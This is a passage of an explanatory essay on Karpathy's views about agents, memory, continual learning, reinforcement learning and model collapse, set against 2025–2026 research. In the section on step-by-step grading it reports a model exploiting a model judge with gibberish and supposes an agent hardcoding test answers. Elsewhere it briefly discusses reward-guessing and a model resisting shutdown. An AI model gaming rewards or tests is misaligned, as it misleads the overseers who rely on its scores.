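Zvi predicted that the cognitive core idea is wrong, because knowledge and varied context are integral to thinking. He wrote that a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb", and pointed to young people as an example. He also noted that developers could easily filter stock tickers out of their data, and suspected that if they hadn't, the rubbish was useful in some way. He accepted that a billion weights might be enough for simple tasks on a phone.

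Goedecke is sceptical for a related reason. People learn to reason from concrete examples and only later apply the method more widely, so a model that loses the examples may also lose the method. He cites Anthropic's finding that larger models also form better abstractions. A small model asked about dogs may use only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "pet" and "animal".

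Search doesn't fully solve this problem, because an agent has to know enough to search for the right thing. An agent repairing the bakery's website can look up how to refund a double payment, but it won't search for this if it has never learned that customers sometimes press the button twice. Karpathy's allowance for basic knowledge covers some of these cases, but each addition makes the core larger. Useful models can probably store far fewer facts than those of 2025 did, but it seems much less likely that a billion weights will be enough for an intern's work.

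### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has since provided a fairly direct test of Karpathy's claim that agents fail at tasks unlike the examples on the internet. An agent has to explore each unfamiliar game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its moves, all without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Earlier versions measured what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls "passive fluid intelligence", while this one requires agents to adapt as they play.

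The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI model that spring scored about 0.5%. Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes as it plays. With a different harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

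Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which the outlet's own coverage had also made, because Sol had used the standard harness. On that same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

The harness matters for interpreting the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, describes giving Sol the same two aids, retained reasoning and condensed history. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its model look better, but if the result holds, Sol had been failing partly because it kept losing what it had worked out,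 not only because the games were new.

Astra also played efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning the games into compact logical rules and tracking them in a shorthand of its own. A system confined to what the internet contains shouldn't be able to do this. Karpathy had never called the weakness permanent, but he proposed to fix it by removing knowledge, and Astra is hardly a model with its knowledge stripped out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which Astra laid out circuit boards, and quotes a customer praising its legal work.

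Karpathy (2025) had already given one reason for caution in December, when he wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Most have answers that a computer can check, so laboratories can build similar tasks and train a model on them until it does well in that small area. A company could make thousands of games in the style of ARC Prize's without seeing the hidden ones. To the extent that Astra had practiced on such games, ARC Prize's were less unfamiliar to it than they looked.

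ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its organisers told Live Science that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Karpathy had said much the same about Go. Still, his October claim was about new problems in general, and that broad claim has held up poorly.

By the spring of 2026, Karpathy was explaining such failures differently. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) published a transcript, tidied by an AI model, of his talk at an investors' event that Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. He had repeatedly asked models to simplify microGPT, his attempt at the smallest possible program for training a language model, and they couldn't do it. He said the task lay outside what reinforcement learning had covered, and that nothing fundamental prevented improvement. His new explanation, that the models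 had too little training rather than too much knowledge, fits Astra's rise better than the old one.

### What the ghost picture predicts

Karpathy (2025) came closest to making predictions from the comparison in *The space of minds*, published on 29 November 2025, which sets out the different pressures that shape animals and language models. Animals have to survive in a dangerous world and get along with one another, which gave them fear, curiosity and a drive for status. Language models first have to predict human text, then earn rewards on set tasks, then please ordinary users in commercial trials. One would therefore expect models to guess what task they are in and what it rewards, to flatter people, and to have very uneven abilities. Evolution pushes animals towards all-round competence because failing at any vital task kills them, but a model faces no comparable penalty for miscounting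 the letters in "strawberry".

The unevenness is the most useful of these predictions because a rival view leads to a different one. If intelligence were a single general ability that rose across all tasks together, a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code wouldn't make silly mistakes about everyday life. In his April talk, Karpathy said that leading models can reorganise that much code, yet might recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. This supports the ghost picture, although he had granted in December that human intelligence is also jagged in its own way.

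Flattery and reward-guessing are weaker evidence, since anyone who thinks training shapes behaviour would expect both. In some other cases, the ghost picture could support opposite predictions. Karpathy said in April that yelling at a model won't make it work better or worse, because it isn't an animal. But people write differently when someone shouts at them, and a model that imitates human text might well do the same. A model also has no inborn drive to stay alive, but it was trained on many stories about people who have one. The ghost picture could therefore explain a model resisting being switched off as easily as it explains the lack of a drive.

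Karpathy seems to have recognised the problem. When he was asked in April what the framing changes in practice, he said he didn't know whether it had "direct practical power" and called it a little philosophical. He mainly wanted people to be suspicious of these systems and to test what they can do.

The comparison is even less help with dates. Knowing that planes aren't birds wouldn't have told anyone in 1900 when planes would carry passengers. To get a forecast from the comparison, one has to name an animal ability that working agents need and estimate how long it will take to build or replace. Lasting memory is a better candidate than the cognitive core. Karpathy talked of 20 years for good conversation with a billion-weight model and only ten for capable agents, so he can't have thought that the agents would have to wait for the core.

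## Memory and learning after training

If a bakery owner tells an agent on Monday that regular customers get 10% off, the agent won't have that information when it starts Tuesday's session. Karpathy told Patel that models with an empty context window are "always restarting from scratch where they were". The agent will probably improve when its maker trains a new model, but the new model won't include the discount either.

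When an agent learns something on Monday from the text in its context window, its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. With continual learning, the model would still have that lesson on Tuesday, along with everything it could do before.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Karpathy similarly couldn't find a counterpart in the models to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. He did think the transformer resembled a piece of the brain's cortex and that reasoning models had something like a prefrontal cortex.

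### Karpathy's comparison with sleep

Karpathy told Patel that he builds up a context window of his own during the day. He thinks that it disappears when he sleeps and that some process distils part of it into the weights of his brain. Language models have no such stage. He suggested that a model could analyse a session at length, write new examples based on it and train on those.

Karpathy wanted new examples because he doesn't think people learn from a book by predicting its next word. He thinks a book prompts them to produce their own thoughts or discuss it with friends, and that they learn by working on the material. A model could do the same with a day's work, although the examples it writes tend to be too similar.

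Only a few of the weights would have to change. Karpathy imagined a small personal set for each user, perhaps a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction built from two much narrower tables of numbers. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 have a total of 131,072, less than 1% as many. That is small enough that a company could store a separate correction for every customer.

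He also wanted much longer context windows. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, and it ordinarily compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Sparse attention compares it with only a selection of them, so a long window takes less computation. Karpathy saw an early version of this in DeepSeek v3.2, which had just come out.

Zvi wasn't convinced that anyone knows how sleep contributes to memory and learning. His doubt about the biology is fair, but engineers can test Karpathy's proposal without resolving it.

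### How a model learns without changing its weights

Patel said that in-context learning comes from gradient descent during pre-training but isn't gradient descent itself. Karpathy didn't fully agree. He recalled a paper in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line and found signs of gradient descent in its internal calculations. His description fits *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

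Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask what y should be when x is 3. The usual approach is to assume that y = Wx, start with W = 0 and measure the error on the N known pairs:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent then changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.4, the change is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The new rule is y = 2x, which gives 6.

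A simplified attention layer can reach the same answer without computing W. It multiplies each earlier x by the new one, uses the result to weight the matching y, and scales the sum by 0.2: 0.2 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set a layer's weights by hand so that it does this. They then trained layers on many such problems, and the trained layers behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent.

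This result covers a very simple case. The layers lacked softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns comparisons into shares adding up to one, and the main experiments used pairs of numbers rather than language. The researchers expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Behrouz and colleagues instead describe ordinary attention as keeping every token and producing its output by comparing the new token with the stored ones, so it does not need gradient descent to reach a solution.

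Karpathy was also careful to say that nobody really knows what in-context learning is doing. The answer makes little difference to the bakery's owner, because even if the agent's layers carried out perfect gradient descent on Monday, the result existed only in the intermediate calculations and disappeared with the context window.

### Bits per token

If pre-training and in-context learning both use something like gradient descent, Patel asked, why does only the second feel like real intelligence? He wondered whether the gap in storage per token, which he had worked out for Llama 3, had something to do with it. His figure for pre-training spreads 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, over 15 trillion tokens:

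(70 × 10⁹ × 16) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

When the model runs, it stores two sets of numbers for each token in the context window. The keys help later tokens find this one, and the values contain what they take from it. Llama 3 does this in 80 layers, with 8 heads (parallel units of attention) per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

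That is 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, which gives his ratio of 35 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the 2.6 million bits store results of calculations on the token and the text before it, which the model keeps to avoid repeating the calculations. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much information the model has taken in. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it can carry at most 17 bits (log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17).

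Even 17 bits is too high, because a trained model can guess much of what comes next. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports an average penalty of about 2.8 per token for models with 760 million weights trained on filtered web text. This penalty is the −log p from pre-training, and dividing it by ln 2 gives about 4 bits. So a token in the context window gives the model about 4 bits that it couldn't have predicted, while Llama 3's weights have room for at most 0.075 bits per training token. The ratio is then about 50, rather than 35 million. This figure is rough because Llama 3 would guess better than these small models, and no model fills every bit of every weight with knowledge.

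Zvi had asked whether the compression was so dramatic, given that most tokens contain little or nothing new. The smaller ratio supports him, although he seems to have read the 320 kilobytes as the size of the whole working memory, when it is the size for a single token. Karpathy's phrase "hazy recollection" is still accurate, because a model that must compress its training text fiftyfold will lose many details.

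The workspace adds to the cost of running the model. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 gigabytes, nearly a third of the 140 gigabytes the weights take. All customers can share one set of weights, but each conversation needs its own workspace.

### Why extra training makes models forget

Training the model overnight on Monday's conversation could teach it the bakery's discount, but it could also damage other skills, because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. The training changes the weights to improve answers about discounts, and nothing in the procedure protects the arithmetic or French grammar that depended on the old values. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting.

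Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model can forget when it learns new facts. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with a LoRA.

The second figure counts against Karpathy's suggestion of a LoRA per person. A user could switch off her LoRA to get the original model back, but her assistant would be much worse while it was on. However, a stream of isolated facts is a harsh test for a small model, and both methods learned better from whole documents rewritten in varied ways. Both still caused more forgetting than Lin and colleagues' own method, described below.

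The usual remedy is replay, in which developers mix samples of the old training data with the new. It works, but Lin and colleagues point out that a model needs more and more replay as it gains experience. Developers also have to preserve the effects of several later rounds of training, such as the one that taught the model to follow instructions. Every night, the bakery would have to train its model on a good sample of internet text along with the one discount.

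### Whether the problem needs a new kind of learning

Patel described an optimistic argument he had heard. In-context learning appeared without anyone designing it, because it helped models predict text. Perhaps lasting memory will appear the same way if reinforcement learning covers many sessions and rewards the model for recalling earlier ones. The model might learn to fine-tune itself or write to an external memory.

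Karpathy replied that he couldn't picture how this would work, because each session starts from the same weights. He is right that rewards can't teach a model to remember if nothing passes from one session to the next. Developers would have to provide a way to carry information over, such as a file that the agent can write in one session and read in a later one. Once the file exists, training could well teach the agent what to put in it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) cites Memory-R1, a system that uses reinforcement learning to make agents better at managing their memories. The optimistic argument is therefore plausible for notes, but much less so for changes to the weights.

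Zvi doubted that continual learning was a separate problem. He credited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the point that, in theory, everything can go in the context window. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, would produce some 6.7 million tokens over 250 working days. With Llama 3's design, holding these in working memory would take 2.2 terabytes, and with full attention the model would have to process all of it for every new token. The objection is a practical one, since a more efficient design could greatly reduce the memory and computation needed.

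A model can also miss information that is in its context window. When Tandon and colleagues hid a number in a long text, a model with full attention and 3 billion weights found it 99% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 86% at 128,000. Commercial models are far larger and presumably do better.

The best recent evidence for Amodei's view comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra, with the same weights, did much better when the software around it preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. Better handling of the context window can therefore improve a model's performance substantially, although those games are much shorter than a year at work.

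Zvi considers sample efficiency, meaning how many examples a learner needs, to be the gap that matters. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day from birth will have encountered about 220 million words, or 290 million tokens, by age twenty. Llama 3's training text was around 50,000 times as long. On a smaller scale, in the trivia experiment, Lin and colleagues filled a batch of 64 training examples with different wordings of a single fact to teach it to the model.

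Still, the agent that heard about the discount on Monday needed to hear about it only once. Models learn efficiently from what is in their context window, but inefficiently when training changes their weights. The step Karpathy finds missing would move a quickly learned lesson into the weights, so sample efficiency and lasting memory are closely connected. Zvi wrote that he could see ways around the sample efficiency problem, but he didn't describe them.

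### Stored notes

The simplest substitute for lasting memory is a text file. Claude Code, for example, looks for a file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts and adds its contents to the context window. If a business owner writes "regular customers get 10% off" in it, the agent will apply the discount in later sessions, although its weights have not changed.

Notes have practical advantages over changed weights. The owner can read, correct and delete them, and they still work when the agent's maker replaces the model. Notes address much of Karpathy's complaint that you can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember.

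Written notes solve only part of the problem. Somebody has to decide what is worth writing down, and the software has to find the right note when there are too many to load together. The agent also starts each day with no information about the business except its notes. These are enough for a rule about discounts, but may not be enough for the judgement that an intern picks up over six months, such as which complaints are serious, because the owner may never have put that into words.

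### Weights that change while the model reads

Tandon and colleagues built a model that trains itself on a text as it reads. Its attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens. After roughly every thousand tokens, it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers by training on those tokens, with the same next-token penalty as in pre-training. A second set of weights in those layers stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The researchers chose the starting weights by running the whole procedure on many texts, so that the model would predict well after these updates.

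With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But when the researchers hid a passkey in the text, the model found it only 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. It seems to have found the passkey only when it was within reach of attention, in the last 8,000 tokens, which make up about 6% of a text that long. The success rate rose roughly in line with that share in shorter texts, to 13% at 64,000 tokens and 24% at 32,000. The updated weights kept a general sense of the text but lost the exact number, which is very close to Karpathy's hazy recollection.

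The updated weights also return to their starting values when a new document begins, so this method would help an agent through a long day of work, but the agent would not retain what it learned the next day.

Behrouz and colleagues at Google use blocks of weights that update at different rates. One block might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. If the fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still contain it and can pass it back. They converted Llama 3 models to this design, trained them on 15 billion more tokens and tested them on sorting tasks in which new categories keep arriving, such as 77 kinds of request from a bank's customers. The converted models were more accurate than ordinary Llama 3 models that had the same extra training and relied on examples in the context window. They were also more accurate than models using an older method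 that holds important weights in place.

Hope, the full version of the design, replaces ordinary attention as well, and it had the usual trouble recalling details. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it found a simple passkey every time, compared with 80% of the time for a transformer. But it found a hidden number 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the transformer, and a long random identifier 25% of the time, compared with 41%. A variant that kept ordinary attention roughly matched the transformer on the two harder tests.

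The researchers took inspiration from how the brain fixes new memories soon after an experience. They left aside the slower process Karpathy had in mind, which replays and reorganises memories later, including during sleep.

### Lasting changes to the weights

Lin and colleagues published their method three days after Karpathy's interview. In the middle of the network they replaced one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, each containing its own small set of weights. The model consults only a few dozen slots at a time for each token. When it learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. The score for slot i is

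(share of this batch's uses that go to slot i) × log((B + 1) ÷ (bᵢ + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text that the researchers ran for comparison, a thousand in this case, and bᵢ is how many of them used the slot. If all thousand batches used it, the logarithm is log(1) = 0, and training leaves the slot alone. If only nine did, it is log(1001/10), or about 4.6, and the slot is a good place to store something new. For each trivia fact, training changed the 500 slots with the highest scores.

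The model learned the facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the unrelated questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full training. Some of this advantage came from a simpler training algorithm that suited this method best, but the model still forgot less with this method when all three used the same algorithm. Karpathy had spoken of changing a small, sparse subset of the weights, which describes this method better than it describes LoRA.

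A serious drawback is that a company would have to build such slots into a model before pre-training it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* avoids this by adding memory layers to existing models. These models again learned quickly and forgot little when trained with the sparse method, while full training taught them less and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

Both projects mainly tested facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution today. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught models skills as well as facts. Their method is the closest of these to Karpathy's idea of sleep, because it trains a model to do without help what it can already do with help in its context window.

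The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees a question together with an expert's answer to it. As the student, it sees only the question and writes an answer of its own. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using the penalty

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for a possible answer and q is the teacher's. Suppose a regular customer buys a $20 cake. The teacher knows about the discount and gives $18 a probability of 0.9. The student gives it 0.05, and both put the rest on $20. The penalty is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.1), which is about 2.0. Once the student gives $18 a probability of 0.8, the penalty drops to 0.04. In practice the researchers got the best results with the two roles swapped in the formula.

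Because the student practises on its own answers, it corrects the mistakes it makes itself and doesn't have to imitate someone else's style. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model. It was about half as far away as a model given ordinary training on the experts' answers, by a standard measure of how much two models' predictions differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well a model with 7 billion weights could learn new knowledge, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that were not in its original training data. They compared their method with two kinds of ordinary training and with stored notes, using a search system that always supplied the right article.

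| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Notes, with perfect search | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, something no article states explicitly. Training on the bare articles taught the model almost nothing, while training on questions and answers drawn from them worked far better. This supports Karpathy's view that learning from a book takes more than predicting its next word. The notes still did slightly better than every method that changed the weights, but only because the search never failed, and no real search system is that reliable.

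The researchers used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in turn (choosing the right software tool, answering chemistry questions and reasoning about medical cases), and it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary training, the model got worse at each skill once it began learning the next. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training and took four times as long. It also had a side effect: the model sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

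The method worked better with larger models. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary training with a model of 3 billion weights, which was too weak to be a good teacher. It beat ordinary training by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. If this trend continues, the much larger commercial models should benefit most.

By the spring of 2026, researchers had small working versions of several parts of Karpathy's sketch, so ten years looks long for memory alone. But catastrophic forgetting had been a known problem for 36 years when he gave his forecast, and none of these experiments covers anything close to a year of varied work. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their models still forget a little, which could add up over hundreds of nightly updates.

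Their models also learned from a prepared set of questions paired with experts' answers. The bakery's owner instead gives her agent half-finished instructions, corrections and changes of mind over the course of a day. Shenfeld and colleagues list learning from ordinary conversations like hers as future work.

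## Learning from rewards and from a model's own text

Shenfeld and colleagues taught their models with experts' answers, which are expensive to write and don't exist for most office work. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so a model can find a solution that no person would have thought of. Karpathy told Patel that this was amazing, but also that "reinforcement learning is terrible". He thought the earlier methods were much worse, because they only taught models to imitate people.

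### One grade for a whole attempt

Karpathy's example is a maths problem with its answer at the back of the book. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took on the way. Developers often standardise the rewards within such a group, which gives attempt i the weight

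Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ s

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation. Here r̄ is 0.03 and s is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.171. Every token of a correct attempt gets a weight of about +5.7, and every token of a wrong attempt gets about −0.18. If one of the correct attempts spent a page on a dead end before starting again, that whole page gets +5.7. An attempt with nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth gets −0.18 throughout.

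Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". When 3% of attempts succeed, learning whether one of them did carries

−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

If the attempt was 1,000 tokens long, that comes to about 0.0002 bits per token. Ordinary text gave the small models in Tandon and colleagues' experiments about 4 bits per token. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, when half the attempts succeed. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing. At a 3% success rate, all ten attempts in a group of ten fail 74% of the time. Karpathy's Universe agent had an extreme version of this problem.

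Many of the method's errors do cancel. The weights in a group add up to zero, so a step that makes no difference to the result gets about as much negative weight as positive. Suppose a third of all attempts include a certain pointless detour. On average, one correct attempt and about 32 wrong ones contain it, and 5.7 − 32 × 0.18 is roughly zero. A useful step that appears in all three correct attempts and in only 20 wrong ones gets 3 × 5.7 − 20 × 0.18, or about +13.5. In any single group, chance typically moves the detour's total nearly 5 points away from zero. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the typical error to about half a point, which makes the useful step easy to tell apart from the detour.

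Karpathy had seen this work years earlier, when he trained a small network to play the video game Pong on his laptop. After each lost game, training made every move in it less likely, including the good returns. After three nights and roughly 200,000 games, the network played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

Averaging can't remove a bad habit that tends to accompany success. If a model succeeds a little more often when it checks its sums five times than when it never checks, training encourages all five checks, although one might have been enough. The method also needs many attempts at the same task. A model can attempt a maths problem hundreds of times for little money, but a bakery owner can't let an agent handle the same week of real customers a hundred times.

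Karpathy said a person would never learn this way. Someone who has solved a problem reviews the solution and decides which parts went well. Patel gave the example of a woman who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. The outcome carries at most one bit of information, but she has learned a great deal from those years. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems.

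Zvi disagreed. He thinks people do use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, because assuming so helps him predict others' behavior and his own. He added that people are smarter about it than "pure RL", partly because they choose what to learn from. Neither man had experimental evidence, and they may disagree less than it seems. A student whose method earns praise will probably use it again, and she may also work out which step deserved the praise. Karpathy thinks language models lack the ability to work out which step deserved it, and he could be right even if people also tend to repeat whatever earns praise.

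### Step-by-step grading

Patel asked why developers hadn't solved the problem by grading every step, a method known as process supervision. Karpathy answered that partial credit is hard to automate. A program can grade a final answer by comparing it with the correct one, but there is no such simple rule for how much credit a partial solution deserves. Laboratories therefore use another language model to judge the work.

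He thought a judge might be good enough for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000, because the model in training would almost certainly come to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. He recalled a case where the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's own training had not included such text, and the judge happened to give it full marks.

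Standardised rewards make this worse. If one attempt in 100 contains a string that fools the judge and the other 99 fail, that attempt gets a weight of almost +10. A mistake that the judge would make once in a million ordinary solutions can therefore become common soon after the model first triggers it.

Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy objected that this produces a new judge with different weaknesses. He believes there are infinitely many, though they would probably get harder to find after a few rounds. Zvi agreed that fixing weaknesses one at a time was likely to fail, and said developers would need to detect automatically when a model was exploiting one. But he thought it was "super doable" to give models something like a person's way of learning.

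The story is better evidence against model judges than against step-by-step grading, because the judge, as Karpathy told it, was marking whole solutions. Ordinary software can sometimes grade the steps. For the bakery's basket, one test could check the subtotal, another the discount and a third the tax, and an attempt that passed two of them would earn two thirds of the reward. An agent could pass a test without doing the calculation, by writing code that returns "8" whenever someone orders two loaves, but a programmer can add tests with other numbers. Karpathy's objection is stronger for work such as answering an angry customer, where ordinary software can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

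### Why ten reflections may be worth little more than one

Karpathy's preferred solution, which he compared with sleep, was for a model to train on examples it has written about its own experience. The obstacle he described is output collapse. When asked to reflect on a book chapter, a model produces a reasonable-looking response, but ten attempts all come out much the same. He called the samples "silently collapsed" because the problem isn't visible in any single one. As a simple example, he said ChatGPT seems to have only about three jokes.

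The usual measure of such variety is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible answer. A comedian with 1,000 equally likely jokes has an entropy of about 10 bits, while a model with three has 1.6.

Karpathy suspected that models lack variety because most of their paid uses don't need it. Patel added that reinforcement learning penalises creativity. For example, if algebra solves a type of problem slightly more often than drawing a diagram, repeated training can favour algebra until the diagrams almost disappear, even though they usually worked too.

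Developers could add an entropy bonus to the reward. Karpathy thought this would probably increase variety but be tricky to control, because a model can also earn the bonus by using very rare words or inventing its own language. Zvi thought the whole problem looked like a lack of skill on the developers' part, and there were many things he would want to try. He also wished Karpathy had given a longer answer.

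Karpathy wasn't consistent about whether the problem is fundamental. He first said there was "possibly no fundamental solution", and that people collapse too, repeating the same thoughts more as they get older. When Patel asked a few minutes later why he thought it was fundamental, Karpathy said he wasn't sure it was and that he hadn't done the experiments.

### Experiments with training on generated text

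Other researchers had done some of them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on that dataset, used the second model to write another, and so on.

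They measured the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p penalty. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 28. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

The models lose rare material first. Suppose one joke in 1,000 is about a lighthouse, and a model writes 1,000 jokes for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions a lighthouse (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), which would leave the next model with no example to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this continues with samples of a fixed size, a model that copies its data perfectly will eventually produce only one answer. The real models they tested also introduced errors. Given a prompt about English church towers, the second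 model mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the text was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

In most of these rounds, generated text replaced the original completely, which no laboratory would do on purpose. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the earlier text and adding to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection to train the next. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. The table gives the average penalty for a model with 9 million weights (lower is better).

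| Temperature | Original stories only | Round 4, new text added | Round 4, text replaced | Round 10, text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

A penalty of 1.82 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 6, and 9.85 to about 1 in 19,000. When the researchers added to the old text, the penalty fell slightly, perhaps because the later models had more to train on. But the amount of text doesn't explain the whole difference, because when they replaced the old stories with increasingly large artificial collections, the penalty still rose to 2.18 by the fourth round at the higher temperature.

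The lower temperature is closer to the case Karpathy worries about, because it makes a model stick to its most likely phrases, much as a collapsed model does. At that temperature, replacing the text did severe damage, but adding to it still did no harm.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. In each round, they fit the model to some data, use it to generate new data with random noise, and fit it again. If the new data replaces the old, the expected error after n rounds is

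c × n

and if it is added to the old, the error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6

The constant c is σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of data points in each round. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10c if each round's data replaces the old data and about 1.55c if it is added to the old data. With addition, the error never exceeds 1.65c, because the data from round i is only 1/i of the total when a model is trained on it. Its noise therefore moves the result by only 1/i as much, which adds c/i² to the squared error.

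These results are consistent with Karpathy's claim that a model collapses if it trains on too much of its own output, but they suggest that a laboratory can avoid the worst effects by keeping its original text, which is easy to do. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists this among the known remedies, along with adding new real data in every round.

Models that avoid collapse can still get worse, however. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models trained on a growing mixture of real and generated data did worse than a model trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, adding to the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. More optimistically, the mathematical model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated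 learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on a stable, well-organised dataset, although it covers networks much simpler than language models.

The word "collapse" causes part of the confusion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to a few kinds of answer. Their experiments with text mainly tested the first, while Karpathy's ten identical reflections are an example of the second. If a laboratory keeps the original chapter in its training data, the ten reflections may do no damage, but the last nine will teach the model almost nothing.

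GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that this experiment used as real data. A small model can evidently learn a lot from a larger one's writing, as distillation also shows. Karpathy was asking for a leading model to improve by learning from its own writing, which is harder.

### How similar the answers are

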